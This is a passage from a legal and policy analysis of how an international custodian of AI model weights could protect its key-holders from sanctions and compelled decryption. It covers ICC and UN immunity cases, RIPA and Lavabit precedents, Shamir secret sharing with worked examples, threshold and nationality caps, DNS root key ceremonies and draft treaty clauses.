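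On 23 November 2026 Judge Jesse Furman refused the injunction and dismissed all but one of the judges' claims. He ruled that IEEPA gave Trump the power to issue the order. According to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*, he called the sanctions a sharp departure from America's support for international judges, but one he was "not free to second-guess". He dismissed the claim that contained the immunity argument, but accounts of the ruling do not describe how he answered that argument.

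The surviving claim is that Rubio acted arbitrarily or abused his discretion when he chose these three people. *Judge Refuses To Block Trump's Sanctions On ICC Judges* (Fredly, 2026) reports that, without the administrative record (the papers on which the State Department based its decision), Furman could not say that the claim was likely to succeed. The government may now have to produce those papers. If they give weak reasons for the decision, the judges could win, but Rubio might then be able to put them back on the sanctions list with better reasons.

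Furman was much more receptive to Americans who wanted to help the ICC. In October he had blocked the government from enforcing the ban on services against two advocacy groups that wanted to send the ICC evidence about Gaza, because the ban restricted speech based on its content. Mail & Guardian's *US court blocks sanctions on groups assisting ICC Gaza investigation* (2026) notes that the order protected only those two groups. On the day he ruled against the judges, he decided to extend the protection to anyone who provides or receives "speech-based services", according to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*.

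Lawyers can therefore send briefs and evidence to a listed judge, but the ruling does not oblige a bank to reopen her account. It would help a key-holder even less. A key-holder would probably be sanctioned for refusing to type in a code, and an American court might not regard that refusal as speech, since it does not consist of words as a judge's decision or a rapporteur's report does.

### Francesca Albanese

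Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer, is the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. The State Department sanctioned her in July 2025 for working with the ICC on efforts to prosecute Americans and Israelis. In a report published a few days earlier, she had accused companies including Lockheed Martin, Caterpillar and Chevron of contributing to Israeli crimes. Her critics say she has abused her position. Hillel Neuer of UN Watch, a Geneva group that monitors the UN, told JNS that she demonizes Israel and excuses its enemies.

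Albanese is an expert on mission, so unlike the ICC's judges she can rely on the General Convention, which the United States has joined. Section 22 grants experts whatever immunities they need to work independently, which gives her a fair argument that a state may not freeze her money because of a report, even if a freeze is not legal process. The judges would have to persuade a court both that the ICC has immunity in the United States under customary law and that this immunity covers sanctions, while Albanese would have to establish only something like the second point.

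The UN could also seek a decisive opinion from the ICJ under Section 30, as it did for Cumaraswamy. The United States has made no reservation to that procedure and cannot veto a request from either the General Assembly or the Economic and Social Council. The ICC has no comparable route against a country that has not joined it.

The Convention might also yield to IEEPA in an American court. American judges apply the later of a treaty and a statute when they cannot reconcile the two, and IEEPA became law seven years after the United States joined the Convention. A judge could reconcile them by holding that Congress never meant IEEPA to reach UN experts, though a judge as deferential as Furman might not.

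UN rules prevented Albanese from suing on her own behalf, so her husband, Massimiliano Cali, and their daughter sued in Washington. They asked for an injunction in February 2026. The government argued that their wait of almost eight months after the listing suggested the harm was not urgent.

In May Judge Richard Leon granted the injunction. In his opinion, attached to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), he treats the order as a content-based restriction on speech. The appeals court later stayed the injunction, and the government put Albanese back on the list, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*.

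The one ruling that helped her rested on American free speech law, not the General Convention, and her relatives had to bring the case. A custodian should not leave its staff to rely on their families to sue. It could give itself the power to sue on their behalf, pay for their lawyers and promise in advance to waive any internal rule that would stop them from going to court.

### Replacement suppliers and blocking laws

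Neither immunity nor litigation has lifted the sanctions, so the ICC and its members have tried to limit their effects. In 2025 the ICC paid its staff several months' salary in advance, in case its bank stopped serving it. It also began to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government. When the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC itself in October 2026, the court said that it and its members had made considerable efforts to keep its work going.

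An organization can replace its software suppliers more easily than its bank. It can run its own email server, but it cannot easily run its own bank, and a small bank with no American business may be unable to send a salary abroad. Replacing suppliers also helps the institution more than the individual official. Even if the ICC gives Bossa a new work email address, it cannot restore her personal account or make an airline accept her card.

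US sanctions would be especially hard on a custodian of AI models, because the most advanced AI chips depend heavily on American companies and technology. The devices that guard its keys might also need security updates from a supplier that the sanctions would bar from helping. Before accepting any models, the custodian should check that it can maintain those devices and recover a key without outside support. A second device maker in another country would help only if it did not depend on American parts.

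Governments can also forbid companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The EU's 1996 blocking regulation, known as the blocking statute, bars European companies from obeying the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission gives permission. Companies can also claim compensation for losses those laws cause them. Belgium and Slovenia, among others, asked the Commission to add the sanctions on the ICC to the annex, but it had not done so at the end of 2025.

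Experience with Iran suggests that the statute would help only partly. The EU updated it in 2018, after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement, but large European companies still left Iran because the American market was worth far more to them.

In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom had cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch. It held that the ban on complying with American sanctions applies even without an order from American officials. If the evidence suggests that a company was complying with the sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. But judges must also consider whether forcing it to keep the customer would cause it disproportionate losses.

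A judge in The Hague could use such a law to challenge her bank, but she would have to bring another lawsuit. The state would help her more if it also guaranteed that a bank would serve her. The Netherlands, for example, could require a publicly owned bank to provide sanctioned officials with euro accounts, and could compensate the bank for any American penalty. A custodian's host state could promise this in the headquarters agreement, before anyone had a reason to sanction the key-holders.

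Diplomatic support has achieved less against sanctions than it sometimes has for detainees. Jordan secured its citizen's release from the Houthis within days. France protested when the United States sanctioned Judge Nicolas Guillou, a French citizen, and called for Washington to withdraw all the measures, but he was still under sanctions ten months later. Sanctions are easier to maintain than detention because the government does not have to feed and guard a prisoner or answer visitors' questions, and it can keep the measures in force for years at almost no cost.

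## Whether immunity would cover a person who holds a decryption key

Unlike a freeze on an official's bank account, a court order for a decryption key requires something of her, so functional immunity should be more useful against it than against sanctions. But no court has ruled on a custodian of AI weights, and a key-holder's lawyer would have to argue from precedents about economists, rapporteurs and bank investigators. The argument has six premises:

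1. The custodian's immunities bind the state that demands the key.
2. The key-holder has a status that those immunities protect.
3. Holding the key, and refusing to use it, are official acts.
4. The demand is legal process.
5. The custodian has not waived her immunity.
6. The police and the courts accept the claim.

She needs all six points to hold. If each independently had a 90 percent chance, the argument would succeed about 53 percent of the time.

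### Laws that compel decryption

Under Section 49 of Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA), an authority with the right permission can send a disclosure notice to anyone it reasonably believes has the key to encrypted data. The authority must have obtained the data lawfully, or be likely to. It must need the data for national security, to prevent or detect crime, to protect the country's economic well-being, or to carry out a public body's legal duties. The demand must also be proportionate, and the authority must have no other reasonable way of getting a readable copy.

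The recipient can usually choose whether to hand over the key or decrypt the data herself. The authorities can insist on the key only in special circumstances, and the police need a chief officer's permission. Under the Home Office's code of practice, *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), they are expected to insist mainly when someone has indicated that she will not decrypt the data even if compelled. The choice would not help a custodian, because either option would give the government the readable copy of the weights it wants.

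If several people in a company have the key, the notice must go to a senior officer rather than an ordinary employee, unless that would defeat its purpose. A custodian that counts as a company under this rule could therefore expect the first notice to go to its director. But a government that thought the director would refuse or warn other countries could argue that the exception applies.

Under Section 53, anyone who knowingly fails to comply with a notice commits a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the notice cites national security. If prosecutors show that the defendant once had the key, the court presumes she still has it. She can rebut this by producing enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. RIPA's sections on encrypted data contain no exception for people with immunity, so any protection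 for a key-holder would have to come from other legislation.

Under Section 54, a notice can also require secrecy in some cases, and breaking that requirement carries up to five years in prison. The recipient may consult a lawyer, but the law has no general exception for telling her employer. This would be a serious problem for an international official, because her immunity belongs to the organization. Unless the notice let her tell the custodian's director, it could stop her from informing the only person entitled to assert that immunity. Her lawyer may make disclosures for legal proceedings, which might offer a way round this, but nobody appears to have tested it for an international organization.

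The United States has no general equivalent of Section 49, so prosecutors have used other laws to demand keys, as they did with Lavabit, a small email company owned by Ladar Levison. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to collect data about one customer's messages, such as when he sent them and to whom, but not their contents. Lavabit's encryption made the data unreadable, and Levison would not bypass it. The government then obtained a warrant for the company's encryption keys.

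Levison objected that the keys would expose Lavabit's other users. The company used only five pairs of keys for more than 400,000 users, so whoever had them could read far more than one person's traffic. The trial judge replied that the government was entitled to the information and would not collect the other users' data. He ordered Levison to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. on 2 August.

Shortly before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until the FBI had a usable electronic copy. Two days later Levison supplied it and closed the company. The appeals court upheld the penalties in *In Re: Under Seal* (2014), an opinion by Judge Agee.

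Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out that the court did not decide whether the government may compel a company to surrender its master keys. Levison's one-sentence objection in the trial court did not preserve the issue for appeal, according to Homan and Kincaid's summary of the case, *United States v. Lavabit* (2014). A key-holder should therefore claim immunity explicitly at the first hearing. Because she cannot waive immunity herself, her silence should not in principle forfeit it, but an American appeals court might still refuse to hear the argument.

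Daily fines like Levison's press a key-holder to comply, because they stop once the key-holder gives in, whereas a British prison sentence punishes a refusal that has already happened. A custodian could pay the fines and keep refusing, but American judges can also jail people until they comply.

### The state and the key-holder's status

The first premise is settled law in countries that have joined the treaty protecting the custodian, and doubtful or false in the others.

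National law can narrow this immunity further. In Britain, an order under the *International Organisations Act 1968* cannot give an organization more immunity than a treaty requires, so a minister could not use one to protect key-holders if the treaty did not provide for it.

For most organizations that Britain has not joined, the order under the Act can grant only legal personality and some tax relief, even if the organization has an office in London and an agreement with the government. An exception allows staff immunities for organizations that deal with internationally traded minerals or farm, forest and fishery products, such as cocoa, but a custodian of AI weights could not qualify. Britain would probably need new legislation to protect the staff of a custodian that it agreed to host but did not join.

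The second premise is also settled for ordinary UN staff, since Article V covers nearly all of them. An independent custodian would have to list the protected categories in its treaty. British orders also grant immunity by category, and the 1968 Act allows broader protection for high officers and experts than for other employees. A staff member and a security company's employee could therefore have different protection even if they do the same job.

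### Refusal as an official act

The third premise rests mainly on analogy. The precedents protect people for things they did in their jobs, such as writing a report or giving an interview. A key-holder might need protection for a refusal, and it is less clear that the word "acts" in the General Convention covers one.

Under a schedule to Britain's *International Organisations Act 1968*, staff can have immunity for things "done or omitted to be done" in the course of their official duties. If the order that applies to the custodian used those words, they would easily cover a refusal to enter a key. The General Convention should probably have the same effect, because withholding a key is as much a part of a custodian's job as entering it.

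Whether immunity would cover a staff member who holds a decryption key would depend on which precedent the judge followed. A judge who followed the International Court of Justice in the Cumaraswamy case would ask whether guarding the key was the staff member's job. The Philippine court in Jeffrey Liang's case held that a crime could not be an official act. The staff member's contract should state that she must refuse any release that the custodian has not authorized, even if a government orders it.

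The argument that a key holder acts officially is weakest when she refuses a release that the custodian has approved, perhaps because she believes the model is dangerous and her colleagues have made a mistake. She is using her official position, but against her instructions, so the custodian could find that she acted privately. The presumption in favour of the organization's finding would then weaken her claim to immunity.

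### The demand, the waiver and the court

The fourth premise is fairly secure when the demand comes from a judge. An order like the one Levison received is plainly legal process, and so is a criminal charge for ignoring a British notice. The notice itself compels its recipient under threat of prison, much as a subpoena does, though a government could argue that it is not legal process because it may come from the police or an intelligence service rather than a court. If a judge agreed and held that only the later prosecution was legal process, the key holder would have to risk a trial to find out whether she was immune.

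RIPA probably does not abolish immunity by failing to mention it. British judges generally presume that Parliament does not intend to break the country's treaties, so they could read RIPA as leaving earlier grants of immunity in place. Parliament could override this presumption with clear words.

Some kinds of pressure clearly fall outside the fourth premise. An officer who merely asks for a key is not using legal process, and neither is a minister who hints that the key holder's residence permit may expire. Immunity from legal process also does not address a burglary by an intelligence service, which is illegal for other reasons.

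The fifth premise is close to settled for the organization itself. A British order for the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprinted by the United Nations, preserves the agency's immunity unless the agency has "expressly waived" it in a particular case. The *International Seabed Authority (Immunities and Privileges) Order 2000* (vLex, 2000) has a similar rule for the body that regulates deep-sea mining. In *Wallace*, Canada's Supreme Court required an express waiver for World Bank staff. The General Convention does not specify how the UN must waive an official's immunity, so a custodian should ask for an express rule covering its staff.

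Even so, if the custodian rents a data centre under a standard contract promising to comply with "all applicable laws", a government might argue that those laws include RIPA and that the promise waived immunity. *Wallace* suggests that this argument should fail, and a sentence in the contract preserving all immunities would make it much weaker.

The sixth premise depends mostly on goodwill. The law is reasonably clear that courts should decide on immunity first and give great weight to the organization's finding. But that finding has no effect if the judge never receives it, and a secret notice could keep the custodian from making a finding at all. A treaty also can't physically stop police from acting before the key-holder telephones the director. Turkey's treatment of Judge Akay shows that a government can hold an official for months while its courts consider the official's status.

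### Documents, devices and memories

*Wallace* held that an organization's archives include all its stored documents, and that a court may not order the organization to produce them. A key may therefore have a second form of protection, whether or not the key-holder has performed an official act. The strength of this protection depends on where the key is.

| Where the key is | Is it a document or archive? | What the protection does not cover |
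|---|---|---|
| On paper | Very probably, if the custodian owns the paper | A photograph the police take before anyone objects |
| On a hardware token | Probably, as an electronic record | The passcode or fingerprint that operates the token |
| In the key-holder's memory | No | Anything she can be made to say |
| In shares held by several people | Probably, for shares on paper or a token | The danger that a government collects enough other shares |

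A key printed on paper is the easiest case. The sheet is a document in the ordinary sense, and the General Convention protects UN documents wherever they are. The clause does not require a document to be informative, though a judge might object that a string of random characters records nothing about the organization's work. If documents had to make sense to an outsider, an embassy's code book would get little protection.

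A token is a small device that stores a key and uses it without revealing it. It is also property, so it is protected whether or not it counts as an archive. The order for the seabed authority gives the authority's "property and assets" immunity from legal process, and the General Convention protects UN property from search and confiscation. A custodian should own its tokens rather than lease them, because the police could argue that a leased token belongs to somebody else.

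Police who seize a token still need a way to operate it. The Home Office code counts biometric data as a possible key, along with passwords, magnetic strips and even sounds. If the token uses a passcode, police need the key-holder to tell them what it is, but if it uses a fingerprint, they might press her finger against the reader without her saying anything. Personal inviolability normally protects against this kind of force, but ordinary UN officials do not expressly have it. A passcode therefore gives an ordinary official better legal protection than a fingerprint, although it also gives an interrogator more reason to question her.

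A 256-bit key can be encoded as 24 words from a list of 2,048, which are much easier to memorize than the digits. If a staff member keeps the words only in her head, there is no document for the archives clause to protect, so she has to rely on functional immunity. Section 18 has a gap for things that officials merely know, and the government might use it to argue that it is asking for a fact and that knowing a fact is not an act. She could reply that she learned the words to do her job, and that reciting them would release the model, which is clearly an official act.

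A threshold scheme divides a key into shares so that a certain number of them can decrypt the file and any smaller number reveals nothing. A holder would struggle to argue that her share is not a key under RIPA, because the definition covers data that gives access "with or without other keys". The code allows separate notices to enough holders to reconstruct the key, or a notice to one holder who undertakes to seek the others' help. A holder is therefore not exempt from a British notice just because her share is useless alone, though complying does less damage when the share reveals nothing by itself.

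A notice under Britain's RIPA cannot demand a key that its owner intended only for electronic signatures and has never used for anything else. Suppose a sealed device holds the weights and releases them only after staff sign an approval. The police could not use RIPA to demand the staff's signature keys, but they could still demand the key inside the device if somebody could extract it.

A better argument may be that the encrypted file is itself part of the archive. A court that cannot order a custodian to produce a document should not be able to get it by ordering an employee to decrypt it. The same reasoning would apply to the combination to an embassy's safe. The argument also covers memorized keys, because it depends on what the key opens rather than where the key is kept.

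RIPA strengthens this argument in Britain because it applies only to data that the authorities have lawfully obtained or are likely to. Another schedule to the *International Organisations Act 1968* provides for the inviolability of an organization's archives and premises. If the order for the custodian included this protection, the police could not lawfully seize the encrypted file from the custodian's servers, and the first condition for a notice would not be met.

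The argument has two weak points. First, a judge might decide that a deposited model is more like goods in a warehouse than an archive, particularly if a company still owns it. The General Convention helps here because it also covers documents "held by" the UN, but the World Bank's treaties mention only "the archives". Second, the government might have its own encrypted copy, perhaps because the developer kept a backup in the country. *Wallace* held that copies outside the organization are not part of its archives, so the police could have the file lawfully and need only the key.

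### Hard cases

Suppose the police arrest a key-holder who was driving drunk, and then ask her about the key. If she is an ordinary official, they may prosecute her for the driving offence, because it is a private act and she has no immunity for it. But they may not compel her to answer questions about the key, because those concern her work, whatever the reason for her arrest. If she were an expert on mission, the arrest itself would be unlawful.

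That distinction is clear in principle but hard to maintain once a custodian has been arrested. A prosecutor might offer to drop the charge if she cooperates. The charge is lawful and the offer is not an order, so immunity from legal process may not prevent the bargain. The custodian could argue that the government was interfering with her independence, and a UN custodian could cite Article 100 of the Charter. Her organization would have to learn of the offer before it could object.

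A contractor would have less protection than a UN official. Suppose the custodian stores its keys with a cloud company, and the police serve an order on an engineer there. She works for the company, and a contract with a UN body does not normally make her a UN official. She might count as an expert on mission if the UN had given her a task personally, but maintaining servers for a supplier is unlikely to qualify.

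The company holding the key could still object that the key is the UN's document or property. The General Convention protects both even when someone else holds them, so the company should have a defence even if its engineer has none. But the company may not want to pay for that defence. Levison closed Lavabit after handing over the keys, but a large cloud provider with government contracts is unlikely to shut down a service for one customer.

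A former employee has immunity for what she did in office, and on the better reading this also covers her refusal to reveal a key after she has left. She knew the key only because of her official work, so an order to reveal it concerns that work, as a subpoena for her testimony would. A narrower reading treats the refusal as the unprotected act of a private citizen, but it would let a government get around immunity by waiting for key-holders to retire.

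British law gives the police a reason to pursue former staff, because RIPA can require someone who no longer has a key to disclose anything she knows that would help find it or make the data readable. A retired engineer might know who keeps the other shares, where the backups are or how the custodian generates its passcodes. Changing the key when she leaves would make her old copy useless, but she would still have this knowledge.

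A key-holder who sells the key has the weakest claim to immunity, because selling it is not part of her job, just as espionage was not part of Gubitchev's or Enger's. The custodian would have good reason to say so, and to waive her immunity in case a judge disagreed. A state could then prosecute her for the sale, but the custodian could still object to an order to disclose the key.

A government might also try to remove an honest key-holder's protection by accusing her of selling secrets. The accusation alone should not be enough, because the organization's finding that she was doing her job carries great weight. A judge would want evidence of a buyer or a payment before setting that finding aside. If a key-holder really had sold the key to the host government, the custodian could not expect that government to prosecute her.

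A national emergency is a harder case because the danger may be real. The ICJ held in its 2025 opinion that a state may not withdraw UN immunities based on its own assessment of security. But general international law recognizes a defence of necessity for a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The ICJ accepted in 1997 that the defence exists but rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to abandon a dam project. A host state would struggle to show that it had no other way if it had not first tried the custodian's own release procedure.

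A judge in the host state might never have to decide whether immunity covers a key-holder, because the government could pass an emergency law that expressly overrides the immunity. Courts in countries such as Britain would have to apply that law. The state would be in breach of its treaty, but the breach would not free the key-holder from prison.

In the last case, a director waives the key-holder's immunity because the host government has threatened him. Under the law of treaties, a state's consent has no legal effect if it results from coercion of the state's representative. A court could apply the same principle to waivers, though there seems to be no precedent. The director would also have to admit that he gave in to the threats, and the government would probably claim that it was only negotiating.

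A waiver of staff immunity might achieve less than the government hoped, because *Wallace* treated that immunity separately from the inviolability of archives. Waiving one would not automatically waive the other. Police could then compel her to answer questions, but the custodian could still resist an order to produce a token. Police could also compel disclosure of a memorized key, unless the judge accepted that an order to reveal it was in effect an order to open the archive.

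### Whether a state should be able to compel disclosure

The case for compelling a key holder to help decrypt a model is strongest in an emergency. Suppose criminals use a leaked copy of a deposited model to attack a country's hospitals, and the country's engineers need the weights to work out how to stop the attack. The custodian could produce a readable copy, but its governing board cannot agree on a release. If immunity covered the key holder, an elected government would have to tell patients that it must respect an unelected employee's refusal to help.

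The government could add that its demand was not unusual, since British law requires everyone else with a key to comply if the demand is necessary and proportionate. RIPA also requires the authorities to make as few copies of a key as possible, store it securely, limit its use and destroy it when they no longer need it. People who suffer loss because an authority neglects these duties can sue. These safeguards are stronger than most custodians' founders would expect in a police raid.

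The government could also argue from the purpose of functional immunity. States granted it so that officials could write reports and make decisions without fear of punishment, and did not have in mind an official who could withhold an asset of great military or economic value. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 AI leaders, officials and experts to rank security priorities, and a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets came first in importance. A state that regards AI models as strategic assets will not readily accept that immunity designed for other kinds of work prevents it from using one in an emergency.

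The reply is that the state agreed to the custodian's conditions, and other states relied on that agreement. If Britain may compel disclosure whenever it thinks its reasons are good enough, so may every other country with a key-holder within reach. Depositors would expect one government to obtain a copy of their models in the first serious crisis. They would either refuse to deposit the models or keep other copies, and the custodian could no longer reassure anyone.

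The safeguards in national law do not solve this, because foreign depositors cannot check whether a government follows them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest monitoring public releases to catch models that developers have released without permission, but that would not reveal an intelligence service running a model on its own computers. A British court might order every copy of a key destroyed, but it could not prove to the Chinese or American government that none remained.

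A custodian can answer part of the government's case by offering to help without handing over the key. It might run the model itself, test it against the hospital attack and send the results. Levison made a similar offer to collect the FBI's data himself, for $2,000. The government refused because he would not provide the data in real time and it could not verify what he sent. A custodian would have to address both objections, for example by working around the clock and letting the state's experts watch the tests without copying the weights.

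The reply is therefore persuasive only if the custodian has a fast procedure for real emergencies. A state that bypasses such a procedure has little excuse. But if an urgent request must wait for a committee meeting next month, many judges would try hard to find a reason to reject the key-holder's claim, and they would find one in several of the six premises.

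## Staffing rules, treaty clauses and divided keys

A key-holder who relies on immunity alone needs a court to accept all six premises, perhaps within hours of her arrest. The custodian can reduce that dependence by making it useless to coerce any one person. A government that detained her would then face the diplomatic consequences of an arrest and still be unable to read the model, so it would have less reason to arrest her. Dividing the key achieves much of this, provided that the custodian also considers the holders' nationalities and where they live. A treaty written for key-holders could close other gaps, although every clause would have drawbacks.

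### How to divide a key

Cutting a 256-bit key into three pieces would be a poor way to divide it, because anyone with two pieces would have only about 10^26 possible keys left to try instead of 10^77, and losing one piece could make the file unreadable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It uses the fact that two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

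Suppose the secret is 7 and any three holders should be able to recover it. The custodian picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and writes the formula f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². The custodian does all the arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The first holder's share is f(1) = 15. The second gets f(2), which is 33 and leaves 16, and the third gets f(3), which is 61 and leaves 10. The custodian then destroys the formula.

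The secret is f(0), the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis. Three points determine the curve, and for these three holders, fitting it by the standard method gives f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). That is 3(15) − 3(16) + 10 = 7. A fourth holder could be given f(4) = 14, and any three of the four could then recover the secret, using different multipliers.

Suppose the police have only the first two shares, 15 and 16. By the same equation, the secret is the third share minus 3. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. No value is more likely than another, so a faster computer would not help them. A real scheme works the same way, but replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

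The holders can also change their shares without changing the secret. They add the values of a second random formula that equals zero at x = 0, such as 4x + x². The shares become 3, 11 and 14, and 3(3) − 3(11) + 14 still gives 7 modulo 17. Combining the first holder's old share with the other two holders' new shares gives 9 instead of 7. The custodian can therefore make a captured share useless, as long as the other holders destroy their old ones.

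### Decrypting without assembling the key

When three holders type their shares into one computer, whoever controls that computer has the whole key. A government could wait for the first authorized release and raid the room. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a way to avoid this by having the holders carry out the cryptographic operation jointly while the key stays divided.

The toy example shows why this is possible. Suppose the holders want to multiply the secret by 2. Each doubles their own share, which gives 13, 15 and 3 modulo 17. Combining these as before gives 3(13) − 3(15) + 3 = −3, which is 14 modulo 17. This is twice the secret, 7, although nobody has revealed a share or seen the secret. An eavesdropper could halve each number here to find the shares, so real schemes use operations that nobody can practically reverse.

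For a file of two terabytes, the custodian would probably encrypt each model with its own AES key, then encrypt that short key so that only the holders acting together could unlock it. A release would give the recipient the AES key to one model and leave the others locked. The holders should generate their shared key jointly, because a machine that creates a key and then divides it has held the whole key.

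These methods are less mature than ordinary encryption. NIST (2026) issued its first call for threshold schemes, including ones for decryption and key generation, in January 2026. In October it was still holding preview talks on proposed submissions. A custodian founded now would probably need its own experts to check the software.

### Choosing the threshold

In a k-of-n scheme, a government that captures k holders can force a release. To block a release, it has to keep n − k + 1 holders away, so that only k − 1 remain. Raising k therefore makes a release harder to force but easier to block.

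Suppose there are nine holders, and a hostile government has an independent 10 percent chance of reaching each of them.

| Shares needed | Captures that force a release | Chance | Absences that block a release | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 5.3% | 7 | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |

Requiring all nine would reduce the chance of a forced release to one in a billion, but there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one absence would block a release.

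The two dangers are less alike than they look in the table. A forced release is harder to undo, which favours a high threshold, but a government can cause absences more easily, which favours a lower one. If the chance of an absence were 20 percent, the chance of a blocked release would rise to about 2 percent with a threshold of five and 26 percent with a threshold of seven. A threshold of five or six therefore seems sensible for nine holders. Forethought's plan is a 6-of-9 scheme, so any four founding states could block decryption.

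### Caps on nationality and residence

These figures depend on the captures being independent, and often the captures would not be. If all nine holders live in country A, one order can reach them all. If there is a 10 percent chance that A's government will issue that order, there is a 10 percent chance of a forced release, whether the threshold is three or nine.

Spreading the holders across more countries greatly reduces the chance of a forced release. In a 5-of-9 scheme with four holders in A and the others in five different countries, the chance is about 4.1 percent, because A needs only one more share. With two holders in A, it falls to about 0.27 percent, which is still three times what it would be if all nine holders were independent.

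The custodian also has to count holders by nationality, since a state can put pressure on its nationals abroad. Suppose the rules allow each state two nationals and two residents among the holders. One state could then pressure two of its nationals living abroad and two foreigners living on its territory. It could not force a release with those four alone, but two such states together might pressure eight holders.

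A combined cap is safer. It allows no state more than two holders who are its nationals, its residents or both. Two states together can then reach at most four holders, so forcing or blocking a release takes at least three states. The following allocation meets the cap with eight states.

| Holder | Nationality | Residence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | C | A |
| 3 | B | B |
| 4 | C | D |
| 5 | D | E |
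| 6 | E | F |
| 7 | F | G |
| 8 | G | G |
| 9 | H | H |

A and D together can reach holders 1, 2, 4 and 5, one fewer than they need. If F joins them, they can also reach holders 6 and 7, and the scheme fails.

A dual national should count towards the caps for both states. The custodian also needs to limit how many holders are in one country at a time, including visitors, so that they do not all attend the same conference in A. Close allies are harder to deal with. Members of the European Union, for example, can arrest people for one another under a common warrant, but counting the EU as one state would leave room for only two Europeans.

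Such rules would also make recruitment harder. The custodian might have to turn away its best candidate because of her passport, or move a share because a holder has married and wants to emigrate. Holders who work in separate countries see less of each other, so they may not notice that one of them is frightened or short of money. Those who work from home, as Judge Akay did, need a secure place for their equipment.

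### Key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

People in many countries already help to guard an important key, although it is used for signing rather than decrypting. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers. The root zone's key-signing key is at the top of this system. An affiliate of ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates the key and publishes the rules for it under the name IANA.

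The key is inside tamper-resistant devices at two facilities, one on each coast of the United States. Several groups control access to it.

| Who | What they control | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers, seven per facility | Metal keys to deposit boxes inside the facility, where the smart cards are | 3 of 7, to activate a device |
| Recovery key share holders, seven in total | Smart cards with shares of the key that decrypts the backup | 5 of 7, to restore a backup |
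| The operator's staff | The secure room and its safes | Two designated people, to open the room |

RIPE NCC (2020), the internet registry for Europe and nearby regions, describes the staff's part in this arrangement. The other two quorums come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). It requires officers and recovery holders to be independent of ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. No person or organization may hold the complete recovery key while it is in use.

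A typical ceremony takes three or four hours and produces three months of signatures. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes his job as part witness and part key-holder. He checks seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags, and his metal key opens one of the inner boxes.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven different countries for the seven officers at each facility. Of the recovery holders, two are American and the others come from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand and Trinidad and Tobago. This is a good spread, but IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that the published countries are citizenships, so the list does not show where people live. The key management policy does not limit how many representatives may share a citizenship or a country of residence.

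The policy also gives every smart card the same PIN, 11223344, and publishes it, so an interrogator could not learn any useful secret from an officer. A custodian could do the same by giving its staff tokens to carry and nothing to memorize. The drawback is that anyone who has the objects needs nothing else, and for the root zone, all the objects needed for a signature are in the same facility.

The operator calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case of travel problems. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) describes how a lock failed during a routine replacement in February 2020, and workers drilled into a safe that would not open. According to slides from ICANN (2020), the operator had also drilled open the deposit boxes of two officers who had resigned.

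The pandemic then kept officers from travelling to the April 2020 ceremony. Four of them gave their credentials to the operator's staff, according to RIPE Labs. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that different staff members in the Los Angeles area kept the credentials separately. Only seven people entered the facility, the officers watched remotely, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. The operator had good reasons and acted publicly, but for a few weeks its own employees, all in one American city, together held more than the three credentials they needed.

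IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) sets out the current rules for emergencies. If too few officers can come, the operator first tries to find another date. It can ask them to send their keys by courier, or it can drill open the boxes while filming. If neither facility is accessible, it generates a temporary signing key elsewhere.

Officers can therefore witness and delay a ceremony but not veto it. That is reasonable for the root zone, where a missed signature could disrupt the internet and the operator can replace a compromised signing key. It would be dangerous for AI weights, because a host government with a drill would probably not need the officers' cooperation. A custodian should keep its key shares in different countries and give nobody a way to override the threshold.

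The custodian could not then fall back on a temporary key either, because only the right key can decrypt an existing file. In a 5-of-9 scheme, permanently losing five shares would destroy the deposit if no other copy existed. The root zone's precautions against this are worth copying. Recovery holders prove once a year that they still have their shares, usually by sending a photograph of the card next to a secret phrase. If more than one share is lost, the operator plans a new division of the key.

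### Clauses for a treaty

Dividing the key protects the model better than it protects the people who hold its parts. A government may still detain a holder out of anger or ignorance, even though doing so is pointless. The founders of a custodian would therefore still need to protect holders by treaty, perhaps with clauses along these lines.

| Subject | Outline of the clause |
|---|---|
| Inviolability | No party may arrest, detain or search a key-holder, or require her to give evidence or use a credential. |
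| Nationals | This protection applies fully in her own state, and no party may make a reservation to it. |
| Archives | The archives include encrypted weights and all keys, shares, tokens and passcodes, even memorized ones. Nobody may compel their disclosure or use. |
| Certification | The director certifies who is a key-holder and which acts were official. Courts must accept this unless the arbitrators overrule it. |
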